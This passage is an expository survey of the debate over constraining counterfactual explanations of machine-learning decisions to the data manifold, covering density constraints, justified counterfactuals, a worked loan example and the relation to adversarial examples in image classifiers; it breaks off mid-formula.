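# Whether counterfactual explanations should be constrained to the data manifold

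## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what keeping it on the data manifold means

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's decision by showing an altered input that would have led the model to a different decision. The usual example is a refused loan. A bank's model refuses an applicant based on their income, savings and debts, and the bank explains the refusal by showing the applicant a somewhat different profile that the model would have approved. Researchers disagree about whether this profile has to look like a real applicant's. Those who require it think that advice based on a profile nobody has is misleading or impossible to follow. Their opponents reply that the applicant asked about the model, that the requirement brings in facts about the population of applicants instead, and that it can hide how the model treats unusual people.

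### The 2017 proposal

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea its present form. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have lent at £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model, and the bank does not have to publish the model. The paper, which concerns European data protection law, names three things a person might want from an explanation of an automated decision: to understand why it was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. An explanation that serves one of these aims may serve another badly, and much of the later debate stems from this conflict.

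They find the counterfactual by optimisation. Write x for the applicant's profile, c for a candidate counterfactual, f for the model's output and t for the output that the applicant wants. The search looks for the c that minimises

λ · (f(c) − t)² + d(x, c)

The squared term penalizes missing the desired decision, d penalizes distance from the original profile, and λ sets the balance between them. The procedure raises λ and solves again until f(c) is close enough to t. The result is the closest counterfactual, which flips the decision with roughly the smallest change. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far cases typically lie from the median, and adding up the results. A change of a given size then adds less to the penalty if the feature varies widely among applicants. This choice of d also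 tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result fits into a sentence.

The formula does not require c to resemble any real person, and Wachter and colleagues saw the consequences in their own experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which can only be 0 or 1 in those data. When they forced race to a permitted value, the grade averages fell outside the normal range instead, at −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling the features brought the averages back into that range.

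In images, a change too small to see can flip a classifier's answer (an adversarial example). From this they concluded more generally that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as its being close to the original input. For tables of personal data, however, they chose to treat the features as independent of one another. One reason was that explanations can help people check their file for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry does not change the related entries. They also thought it extremely hard to model accurately how the features depend on each other and then convey that model to a layperson.

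### The data manifold

The data manifold is the part of the space of possible inputs where real cases lie. The term comes from mathematics, where a manifold is a smooth surface, and it suggests that real cases lie on a thin sheet inside a much larger space. Most writers on counterfactuals use it more loosely to mean the combinations of features that occur together. A profile is on-manifold if it falls inside this region and off-manifold otherwise. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in their review *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, illustrate the choice with two paths from a refused application to an approved one, a short path that leaves the manifold and a longer one that stays on it. They prefer the longer path because they find it hard to trust the classifier on a combination of features completely unlike any in its training data.

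There is no agreed way to measure whether a counterfactual lies on the data manifold. Some methods measure the distance to the nearest recorded case, some measure the density of cases along the path to the counterfactual, and others train a second model to represent the data. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this variety that what counts as a realistic case is open to interpretation. It helps to at least separate impossible values from rare combinations, as *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) does by listing domain consistency and density consistency as different constraints. A grade average of 8.4 is outside the domain, and a simple cap on the variable would prevent it. A cap would not exclude a young person with large investments, an example from *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo,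 2026), because each value is ordinary and only the combination is rare. The dispute is about cases of this second kind, since nobody argues for allowing impossible values.

A counterfactual can be on the manifold and still be out of reach for the person who receives it. Recourse means the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one, and these have to suit that person. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out that a density constraint only helps to verify that the counterfactual could be some observed person. It also warns that if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest around the ethnic majority, and people from minorities may then get worse explanations.

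### Three ways to impose the constraint

The most direct method is to set a density threshold. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) keeps the search for the smallest change but requires the estimated density of the desired class at the counterfactual to be at least δ. It estimates the density with a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. A point is then dense enough if it lies inside one of several ellipsoids, so the method solves the problem once for each ellipsoid and keeps the closest counterfactual. De Oliveira and colleagues instead use an outlier detector, which rejects a candidate if a few splits of the data are enough to isolate it. Both methods require someone to choose the cut-off.

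Other methods search in the latent space of a generative model, which learns from the data to produce realistic inputs. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, train one on the same records as the decision model. Its encoder compresses a profile into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into a profile. Their procedure, REVISE, encodes the refused applicant's profile, changes the code in small steps, and stops when the decision model approves the decoded profile. Because every candidate comes from the decoder, it should resemble the training data. But for one client in a set of credit records, REVISE produced a profile whose highest bill of the past six months was about 1,549 and whose most recent bill was about 2,060, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues note. A generative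 model only estimates the manifold, and its errors can carry over into the explanation.

One can also restrict counterfactuals to training cases. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) links each training case to its near neighbours and gives links through sparse regions a higher weight. It then looks for the path with the lowest total weight that ends at a case which the model approves with enough confidence and which has enough other cases around it. Every case on the path, including the counterfactual, is a real record. Artelt and Hammer see this restriction as a major drawback when data are sparse. The nearest suitable record may then be far away.

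### Validity, plausibility and faithfulness

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired decision for it, and running the model once is enough to check this. Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real cases, usually those of the desired class. Judging plausibility requires an estimate of that distribution but not access to the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model has learned.

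In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. If the model has learned the data well, the two distributions are close and one counterfactual can be both plausible and faithful, but if it has learned the data badly, a realistic counterfactual will misrepresent the model. Validity can't be used to choose between candidates, because a model gives the same decision to many inputs, so very different counterfactuals can all be valid.

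The terminology in early papers can be misleading. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) uses "counterfactual faithfulness" to mean that a counterfactual is not a local outlier and is connected to regions with many correctly classified cases. Most later authors call this closeness to the data plausibility, and it reveals little about what the model has learned.

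Plausibility started out as one desirable property among several, but many authors now write it into the definition of a counterfactual. In their 2020 survey, Karimi and colleagues require a contrastive explanation to lie in a "plausible" part of the input space. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, a method for images, quote the 2017 definition and object that it can yield examples that are unlikely under the true distribution of the data. They adopt Artelt and Hammer's definition instead, which requires a counterfactual to meet a density threshold as well as change the decision. In practice, they approximate the threshold with a generative model rather than compute the density. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise treats plausibility as necessary for an explanation to be practically useful. Under a definition like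 that of Sevellec and colleagues, an unrealistic input that flips the decision is not a counterfactual explanation, so the definition assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a profile outside the data can explain a decision.

### A constructed example: income and deposits

The following example is constructed, with invented numbers, and small enough to calculate by hand. A bank's model uses two features, declared income (x1) and deposits into the applicant's account (x2). Both are standardised: 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Deposits follow declared income very closely, with a correlation of 0.99. The model approves an application if

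2·x1 − x2 ≥ 1

so declared income counts in the applicant's favour and deposits count against. The applicant is average in both respects, at (0, 0), scores 0, and gets a refusal.

To find the closest counterfactual, put the weights into a vector, w = (2, −1). The profiles that score exactly 1 form a straight line, and the shortest way to a line meets it at a right angle, which here means travelling in the direction of w. The end point is

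w / (w'w) = (2, −1) / 5 = (0.40, −0.20)

where w'w is the sum of the squared weights. The change has length 0.45.

The most probable approved profile requires an assumption about the applicants, and the simplest is that they follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Its covariance matrix S has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 in the other two places. Under a Gaussian, the density at a profile c falls as the quantity c'S⁻¹c grows, so the task is to make this quantity as small as possible among profiles that score 1. The solution is

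Sw / (w'Sw) = (1.01, 0.98) / 1.04 = (0.97, 0.94)

with length 1.35. The quantity c'S⁻¹c is 18.0 at the closest counterfactual and 0.96 at the most probable approved profile. Raising e to half the difference gives the ratio of the densities, about 5,000.

The table adds two other profiles from the same line. The gap is income minus deposits, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. This standard deviation is only 0.14 because income and deposits are nearly the same.

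| Profile scoring exactly 1 | Income | Deposits | Length of change | Gap | Density, closest = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Change in income alone | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 15 |
| A compromise | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 2.1 | 740 |
| Most probable approved profile | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.35 | 0.2 | 5,000 |

All four are valid. The closest counterfactual requires an income so far above deposits that only about one applicant in 90,000 declares such a gap. The most probable approved profile is ordinary, but reaching it requires raising deposits by nearly a full standard deviation, and the model lowers an applicant's score as deposits rise. Making only that change would reduce the score from 0 to −0.94, while making only the accompanying rise in income would increase it to 1.94, almost twice the score needed for approval.

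A milder constraint, such as a minimum density, has the same problem. The counterfactual is then the first point that meets the density threshold on the line from the closest counterfactual to the most probable approved profile. With a threshold of only about 1/330 of the density at that profile, the counterfactual leaves deposits unchanged. Any stricter threshold produces advice to raise deposits.

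Swapping the weights gives a model that rewards deposits and penalises declared income. The closest counterfactual changes from (0.40, −0.20) to (−0.20, 0.40), and the most probable approved profile changes from (0.97, 0.94) to (0.94, 0.97). An applicant could hardly tell the two models apart from their realistic counterfactuals, even though the models give each feature weights of opposite sign.

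The formula shows why the difference between the models almost disappears. The vector w contains the model's weight for each feature. The vector Sw contains each feature's covariance with the model's score across all applicants. For deposits this covariance is positive, 0.98, because people with large deposits tend to declare large incomes, which raise their scores. In a Gaussian population, the most probable approved profile is also the average of all applicants who score exactly 1, so it accurately describes the people who just get a loan. The model's negative weight on deposits affects this profile only in the second decimal place.

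A negative weight of this sort can make a classifier more accurate. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study models in which one feature contains the signal plus some noise and another, the suppressor, contains only the noise. The suppressor has no relation to the outcome, but subtracting it recovers the signal, so the best possible classifier gives it a negative weight. They prove that whenever the two features correlate, the closest counterfactual changes the suppressor too. They regard this as a fault because a reader may conclude that the suppressor matters, and they favour covariance times weights, the same Sw as above, for assigning it zero importance. However, they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which is a fact about the data. Changing the suppressor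 still changes the classifier's output, so an explanation of the classifier has reason to mention it. Researchers disagree over the same question in feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its features, often using Shapley values.

An applicant who follows the closest counterfactual can also be refused. Suppose the applicant raises income by 0.40, as it suggests, but the larger salary is paid into the account, so deposits rise by 0.396 instead of falling by 0.20 as the counterfactual requires. The score is now about 0.4, and the bank refuses again. If deposits always rise in step with income, approval requires an income of 0.99, close to that of the most probable approved profile. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether raising income causes deposits to rise in this way.

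### The two positions

Poyiadzi and colleagues defend the constraint on two grounds. First, a counterfactual from a region with no data may set an unachievable goal, as when an insurer advises an applicant with a severe disability to do more sport. Nobody in the data has been in the recommended position, so there is no precedent for reaching it. Second, classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, so a loan applicant who reaches such a profile may be approved and then default. The first argument concerns what a particular person can do, and a list of unchangeable features could address it without considering density. The second is harder to answer because it applies to any applicant who intends to act on the advice, however able and willing.

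Altmeyer and colleagues reply that using a second model to make explanations realistic shifts the task of learning what realistic cases look like from the model under examination to that second model. The resulting explanation may look right to people and still fail to describe the model whose decision they asked about.

Artelt and Hammer prove that requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can make it redundant to require that the classifier approve it. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on the real distribution, and we look for the closest profile whose density in the approved class is at least δ. The classifier approves every profile that meets this threshold, so the search can ignore the classifier and use only the data. Any two such classifiers therefore give the same applicant the same plausible counterfactual, even if they treat every unusual profile in opposite ways. Real classifiers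 make errors, but a second theorem requires only that the classifier be right about the applicant and about the nearest sufficiently dense profile of each other class. Artelt and Hammer welcome the result because it simplifies the computation. It is a drawback for an applicant who wants to contest the decision, because wherever the theorem holds, the explanation would have been the same under any other model that meets the condition.

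## Counterfactuals that no training case supports: the 2019 experiments of Laugel and colleagues

One reason Poyiadzi and colleagues give for the manifold constraint is that classifiers are less reliable where data are sparse. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, provided the first systematic evidence of how this unreliability affects counterfactuals.

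A classifier gives an answer for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. It can therefore have small pockets where it gives the favourable answer even though they contain no training case with that outcome. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have held their job for 14 to 15 months but refuses otherwise identical applicants at 13 or 16 months, and no past borrower in the data matches the approved applicants. For an applicant at 13 months, a search for the smallest change that would win approval lands in this pocket. The resulting explanation, that one more month in the job would have secured the loan, is true of the model but has no support in the data.

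Laugel and colleagues call such pockets artefacts and attribute them to a model's lack of robustness and to its predictions in areas the training data did not cover. They trained two classifiers on a small dataset of iris flowers, both with 78% accuracy. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, left a tiny isolated square of one class inside the territory of another. A support vector machine assigned an empty corner far from the data to one of the classes. They accept that this does no harm in prediction, because a classifier needs to generalise to new cases, but they object to its effect on explanations. For a physician using a diagnostic tool, for example, an explanation that rests on no existing medical case would be useless and possibly dangerous. Many counterfactual methods only query the model and have no access to its training data, so they cannot distinguish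 an artefact from something the model learned.

### Justified and unjustified counterfactuals

Laugel and colleagues propose that a counterfactual should be justified, meaning that a path, not necessarily straight, connects it to a real case without crossing a decision boundary. Formally, given a classifier f, a counterfactual e, and a training case a that f classifies correctly, the case a justifies e if f(e) = f(a) and there is a continuous path h, with h(0) = a and h(1) = e, such that f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t between 0 and 1.

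Nobody can check every point on a continuous path, so the testable version uses a chain of points from e to a instead. Each point is less than a distance ε from the next, and the model gives all of them the same decision. The smaller ε is, the closer the chain comes to a continuous path.

Under this definition, the model should treat the counterfactual and the training case alike "for similar reasons", so a user who trusts the model on the training case can also trust it on the counterfactual. In a doctoral thesis that continues this work, *Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers*, Laugel (2020) notes that the argument assumes correct labels in the training data. The definition also needs numerical features, since there is no continuous path between two occupations, for example. The thesis leaves out non-numerical features, which is a considerable restriction for credit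 files.

### The Local Risk Assessment procedure

To find out how common pockets are, Laugel and colleagues designed a test that examines the surroundings of one case x at a time. The test uses the training data, unlike the explanation methods it is meant to check.

1. Find a₀, the nearest training case that the model correctly places in the other class, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it. Since a₀ would itself serve as a counterfactual, the closest counterfactual can't be farther away than this.
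2. Sample a large number of points uniformly from the ball, run the model on each, and keep those that get the same decision as a₀.
3. Sort these points and a₀ into clusters with a standard algorithm, DBSCAN, which puts two points in the same cluster if a chain of steps shorter than ε links them. All points in the cluster of a₀ are justified.
4. The remaining clusters might still connect to a training case outside the ball. Take the next nearest suitable case, a₁, sample the shell between the distances of a₀ and a₁, and see which clusters extend into the shell and join a₁. Continue with wider shells until every cluster has either reached a training case or stopped growing. A cluster that has stopped growing is a pocket.

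Two scores summarise the result. Write n_U for the number of unjustified points in the original ball and n_J for the number of justified ones. S is 1 if n_U is above zero and 0 otherwise, so it records whether there is any pocket near x. The other score is the pockets' share of all the counterfactuals in the ball:

R = n_U / (n_U + n_J)

The test can miss real pockets and report false ones. If ε is too large, a chain can cross a strip where the model predicts a different class, and a pocket is then wrongly counted as justified. If the sample is too sparse, it can miss a small pocket. It can also miss a narrow corridor between a region and the data, and the procedure then reports a pocket that does not exist. Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour, and average the scores over ten runs. In his thesis, Laugel adds that the number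 of samples should rise as the shells widen, but he keeps it constant to avoid problems with memory and convergence.

Laugel and colleagues tested the procedure on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. They trained a forest of only three trees on 70% of the points, and it classified 98% of the rest correctly. Each tree divides the plane into rectangles, and the three trees' combined votes can assign a small rectangle to a different class from everything around it. Near one point of the blue class, the procedure found a red square that contained no red training point. Laugel and colleagues report an R of 0.33 for this point, meaning that a third of the nearby counterfactuals were in that square. The model's accuracy was high despite this because accuracy is measured only where there are data.

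### What the tests found

In the main experiment, Laugel and colleagues applied the procedure to every test case in four datasets. Two are toy problems, and the others contain Boston house prices and records that the news organisation ProPublica collected to study predictions of reoffending. The model was a forest of 200 trees. For the house prices, they also tried a support vector machine to check that the problem was not specific to forests.

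| Data and model | Cases with a pocket nearby (mean S) | Pockets' share of nearby counterfactuals (mean R) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| House prices, forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| House prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 26.6% |

S is 1 if even one sampled point falls in a pocket, however small, and many cases can be near the same pocket, so the figure of 81% does not mean that four out of five people would receive an unjustified explanation. R does not give that proportion either, because it measures only a share of the volume, and a method that looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes will miss a pocket if the main boundary is closer.

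Laugel and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test the explanations themselves. They selected the cases with R of at least 0.25, generated counterfactuals for them with three existing methods, and searched outwards from each counterfactual for a training case it connected to. Growing Spheres, an earlier method of their own, looks for the nearest point of another class. HCLS looks for the point that the model assigns to the other class with the most confidence, within a limited distance. LORE fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions around the case and derives the counterfactual from the tree. Laugel and colleagues modified LORE to return a single point.

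On the toy data, between 63% and 83% of the counterfactuals were justified. On the house price and reoffending data, between 84% and 100% were, although the experiment covered only cases with many unjustified points around them. Laugel and colleagues stress the low end of the range and conclude that the methods are vulnerable. The results for the real datasets also support a milder reading, that pockets of unjustified points are often nearby but the counterfactuals usually fall outside them.

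Laugel's thesis makes the milder reading harder to defend. In the same kind of test, Laugel found that 59% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified on German credit records, but only 30% on data about the popularity of online news articles. On reoffending data, the thesis reports 70% for Growing Spheres, compared with 94% in the 2019 paper. The two experiments split the data differently, and a difference this large means the percentages are only a rough guide.

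Averaged over the five datasets in the thesis, 62% of counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified, compared with 74% from HCLS and more than 90% from LORE. The average distance from the original case rose in the same order, from 0.90 to 1.38 and 1.46. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* that methods can reduce the risk of unjustified counterfactuals by giving less local explanations. Requiring a confident decision is not enough to avoid them, since HCLS aims for confidence and still produced some.

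### How common pockets are in other models

Whether a model has pockets depends heavily on its type. Laugel and colleagues ran the procedure on five kinds of classifier and six datasets. On average, 63% of cases had a pocket nearby with random forests, 54% with XGBoost (another method that combines many trees), 39% with support vector machines and 29% with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. On the German credit data, the figure was 93% for both tree methods, though they point out that all these cases may be near the same pocket. Logistic regression cannot have pockets because it splits the input space into two connected halves, and a single decision tree cannot have them because it only creates a region where training cases have fallen.

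Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, help explain why forests do badly. A forest divides the input space into cells and gives the same answer throughout each cell. On several small datasets, a handful of trees produced more than a million cells, and the number of cells containing data can't exceed the number of data points. Neighbouring cells with the same answer merge into larger regions, so most empty cells are not pockets. But almost every cell has no training data to check the forest's answer against.

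Their remedy is to search only the cells that contain data. In an ordinary forest each cell is a box, so a straight line joins the counterfactual to the data point in its cell without crossing a boundary. If that point is a training case and the model classifies it correctly, the counterfactual is also justified. The restriction again makes the change somewhat larger than necessary.

Neural networks for images seem to behave differently. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took pairs of images that a network had put in the same class and looked for a path between them that never left the class. In one set of 1,000 pairs, one image was an ordinary photograph and the other was a photograph of something else, altered just enough to make the network assign it to the same class. The altered image is in effect a closest counterfactual.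 They found a path for every pair. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions on the activation function, a network whose hidden layers are no wider than its input can only produce connected regions, so such a path always exists.

The most recent evidence supports the same conclusion but does not rule out pockets. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) drew loops through four photographs of the same predicted class and tested whether they could fill each loop with a surface of images also predicted to be in that class. At the resolution they tested, they succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six networks. But every loop began with real photographs, and a pocket by definition contains none. A surface can also easily pass around a pocket in a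 space with thousands of dimensions. The altered photographs of Fawzi and colleagues are the more direct test, because a search for counterfactuals would produce images of that kind.

### Connection is not density

A counterfactual can be justified without being anywhere near the data. Fawzi and colleagues also paired photographs with images of random noise, which they had altered slightly so that the network put them in the same class as the photographs, and again found a path for all 1,000 pairs. The network is unlikely to classify the noise and the photograph for similar reasons, even though a path connects them. A region without pockets can also contain unusual profiles. The model in the income-and-deposits example is linear, so even the closest counterfactual counts as justified, although only one applicant in 90,000 declares such a gap.

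In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) treat closeness to the data as a separate requirement. They measure it by taking the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of its class, and dividing it by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, Growing Spheres produced a counterfactual with a ratio of 0.82, about as close to the data as neighbouring cases are to each other, while HCLS produced one with a ratio of 12.98. A counterfactual can be close to a training case and still be separated from it by a narrow strip of the other class.

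The experiments on pockets are therefore weaker evidence for a density constraint than they may seem. They show that a search can return a counterfactual in a region where no training case supports the decision. A method can prevent that by checking that the counterfactual is connected to a training case, without requiring it to resemble a typical one.

### Artefacts as part of the model

The main reply to the argument from artefacts is that artefacts are part of the model too. The bank in the invented example really would lend to an applicant with 14 months in the job. Laugel's own thesis makes this point about some odd-looking images that Growing Spheres generated. The method is meant "to explain the classifier decision, not the reality it is approximating", and a strange result may be evidence that the model's boundary is in the wrong place.

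The physician uses the model only to learn about the patient, and learns little about the disease from a decision that no medical case supports. The loan applicant, by contrast, cares about the model's decision itself, which has the same effect whether or not past cases support it.

An unjustified decision can still be correct. In another half-moons experiment, Laugel and colleagues limited the depth of a forest's trees to 10, down from 14. The pocket near the chosen point merged with a larger region of the same class. The decision inside the pocket stayed the same, but the strip that had separated it from the data was gone.

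Whether to filter out pockets depends on how the applicant will use the explanation. An applicant who intends to act on the advice has good reason to avoid a pocket, because the target is narrow and the bank may retrain the model before they reapply. In the example, a delay of a few weeks leads to another refusal. A justified counterfactual is usually safer advice, even if it requires a larger change. But an applicant who wants to contest the refusal loses evidence if the bank filters pockets out. The model approves people at 14 months and refuses them at 13 and 16, which is a strong sign that it is arbitrary at this point. The filtered explanation would replace that evidence with a reason that sounds sensible.

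Developers have the most use for the finding, and they also have the training data that the procedure needs. Laugel suggests that methods which only query the model may be better suited to debugging than to explaining decisions to users. Routine checks won't reveal pockets to developers, though, because a counterfactual in a pocket is valid. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that there are still no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking validity.

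Removing the pockets from the model would help both kinds of applicant, because a search could no longer land in one. On the house-price data, Laugel and colleagues found that a smaller share of nearby counterfactuals fell in pockets when the forest's trees were shallower or the support vector machine was smoother, which suggests that overfitting is part of the cause. It is not the whole cause, because a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training case overfits badly but has no pockets, while one that takes a vote among the three nearest can have them. They found no setting that reliably removes pockets, and they leave open how to train a classifier without them and without losing much accuracy. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) pursues the related aim of training models to have plausible counterfactuals.

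## Image classifiers: when a counterfactual is an adversarial example

In photographs, the closest counterfactual is usually an adversarial example, a picture that looks the same as the original to a person but that the classifier labels differently. The change is a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, which nobody can make sense of in the way an applicant can make sense of advice to earn £15,000 more. Checking that a path connects the altered picture to a real case would not filter it out, since Fawzi and colleagues found such a path to an ordinary photograph every time they tried. The manifold constraint looks most necessary for image classifiers.

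### Why the smallest change is invisible

Browne and Swift (2020) show in *Semantics and explanation* that researchers who attack classifiers and researchers who explain them solve the same problem. Given a classifier f and an input x, both look for the input x' closest to x, by some distance d, that f assigns to another class. Attackers had been doing this since 2014, and Wachter and colleagues themselves described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

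The results differ so much from a loan explanation partly because images have so many features. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input that the classifier labels differently is therefore more likely to come from a region the training data did not cover, where the classifier is unreliable, than to be a real image of another class.

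Small changes to many pixels also add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. We move every value by 0.004 in the direction that raises the score. Each change is only about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, but together they raise the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 would raise it by at most 0.01.

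*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect geometrically. The usual search changes the image in the direction that raises the desired class's score fastest, and this direction very probably points straight off the manifold. One example starts from a photograph of a person whom the classifier did not label as blond. A search over pixel values made the classifier 99% confident that the person was blond, but the changes looked like noise. A search through the latent space of a generative model reached the same confidence with changes that a viewer can recognise.

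Their calculation shows why the second search behaves differently. Let ∇f be the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that records how each pixel of the decoded image responds to a change in the code. A step of size η over pixel values changes the image by η·∇f. A step of the same size in latent space changes it by approximately

η · J J' ∇f

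A well-trained decoder produces hardly any images off the manifold, so its output barely moves in off-manifold directions. Multiplying the gradient by J J', where J is the decoder's Jacobian, therefore removes most of the gradient's off-manifold component. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this component vanishes as the manifold becomes thinner, provided the generative model fits the data well.

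### What separates the two

Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between an adversarial example and a useful counterfactual. Attackers choose distance measures that favour small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. Adversarial images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they do not come from a possible world. Freiesleben paraphrases this second point as adversarial examples coming from "impossible worlds".

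Browne and Swift reject both answers. Changing a single pixel is as sparse as a change can be, and it is enough to make a classifier misclassify most images, but the result still explains nothing. Adversarial images evidently don't require an impossible world either, since people have printed them, photographed the prints with cheap cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs.

Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in the meaning of their features. Income and age mean something to the person who receives the explanation, so a counterfactual that changes them can be informative even when it is embarrassing. If it shows that a hiring decision depended on race, it gives the candidate a reason to disregard the decision. The redness of one pixel has no such meaning. Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaningful features inside the network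 instead. An explanation might be that the classifier would have labelled the image "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that this example is contrived, since many units have no clear meaning, and researchers have found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

If they are right, the manifold constraint helps with images mainly because it leads to changes people can recognise and name, and much less because the resulting picture is probable. Defenders of the constraint rarely give this reason. Searching a latent space tends to change hair or a smile instead of scattered pixels.

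Freiesleben objects that meaningful features do not prevent attacks. An applicant might get a loan by declaring two more pets than they own, because the bank is unlikely to check. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but the model still misclassifies the applicant. Freiesleben instead proposes misclassification as the criterion, so that an adversarial example must be misclassified while a counterfactual need not be.

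The argument for this criterion uses an imaginary perfect classifier, which gives the correct answer for every image that has one. A search for the image nearest to a handwritten 3 that gets a different answer might return a 9 that looks much like the 3. This 9 is a counterfactual, and it shows what distinguishes a 3 from a 9 for this classifier. It cannot be an adversarial example, because the classifier is right to call it a 9. A model can therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two are not the same thing.

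The argument separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples, but a good classifier may still have unrealistic counterfactuals. A perfect classifier is right about images that have a correct label, but the closest image to a 3 that it labels as a different digit could be a scrawl that is neither digit. That scrawl wouldn't be an adversarial example either, because it has no correct label.

Freiesleben's definitions are as follows, with ε for the largest change that an attacker will accept:

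- A counterfactual to x is an input c for which d(c, x) is as small as possible while f(c) ≠ f(x).
- An adversarial to x is an input a for which f(a) ≠ f(x), d(a, x) < ε, and f(a) differs from the true label of a.

Neither definition includes realism, because Freiesleben wants definitions that hold whatever the user intends, and how realistic a counterfactual should be depends on its purpose. Someone who plans to act on a counterfactual often needs one that fits the data, but someone who wants to contest a decision or find a bug may prefer a misclassified one, which is easier to find at the edge of the manifold or just outside it. An attacker may want a realistic image because it attracts less suspicion.

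This conflicts with the definition that Dombrowski and colleagues use, in which a counterfactual must lie on the data manifold. Freiesleben also requires the smallest change, which is a problem for realistic counterfactuals. Suppose a profile makes the same changes as the closest counterfactual but also changes the applicant's gender, which has no effect on the model. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender was a cause of the refusal. A constraint that forces extra changes for realism could mislead in the same way. Researchers can avoid the conflict in wording by building realism into the distance d, but the explanation still contains the extra changes.

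### The same search on the manifold

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the outputs of the two kinds of method. Their first results assume that the model is linear near the input, with a score g(x) = w'x + b that is zero at the decision boundary. DeepFool, a well-known attack, then changes the input by

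−g(x) / (w'w) · w

In the income-and-deposits example, this change leads exactly to the closest counterfactual.

The method of Wachter and colleagues also moves along w in a linear model. If it aims for the boundary and λ is now the weight on distance, its output differs from DeepFool's by

|g(x)| · ‖w‖ · λ / (w'w · (λ + w'w))

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The difference disappears as λ approaches zero. For other targets and for a second attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the difference, and these shrink as the input's score approaches the target. For certain hyperparameters the outputs coincide.

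Their result on generative models matters more for the manifold dispute. They compare C-CHVAE, the counterfactual method from the 2020 paper by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, with an attack that searches a latent space for "natural" adversarial examples. If both use the same encoder and decoder, and no feature has to stay fixed, they minimise the same objective. The outputs can then differ by at most

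L · (r₁ + r₂)

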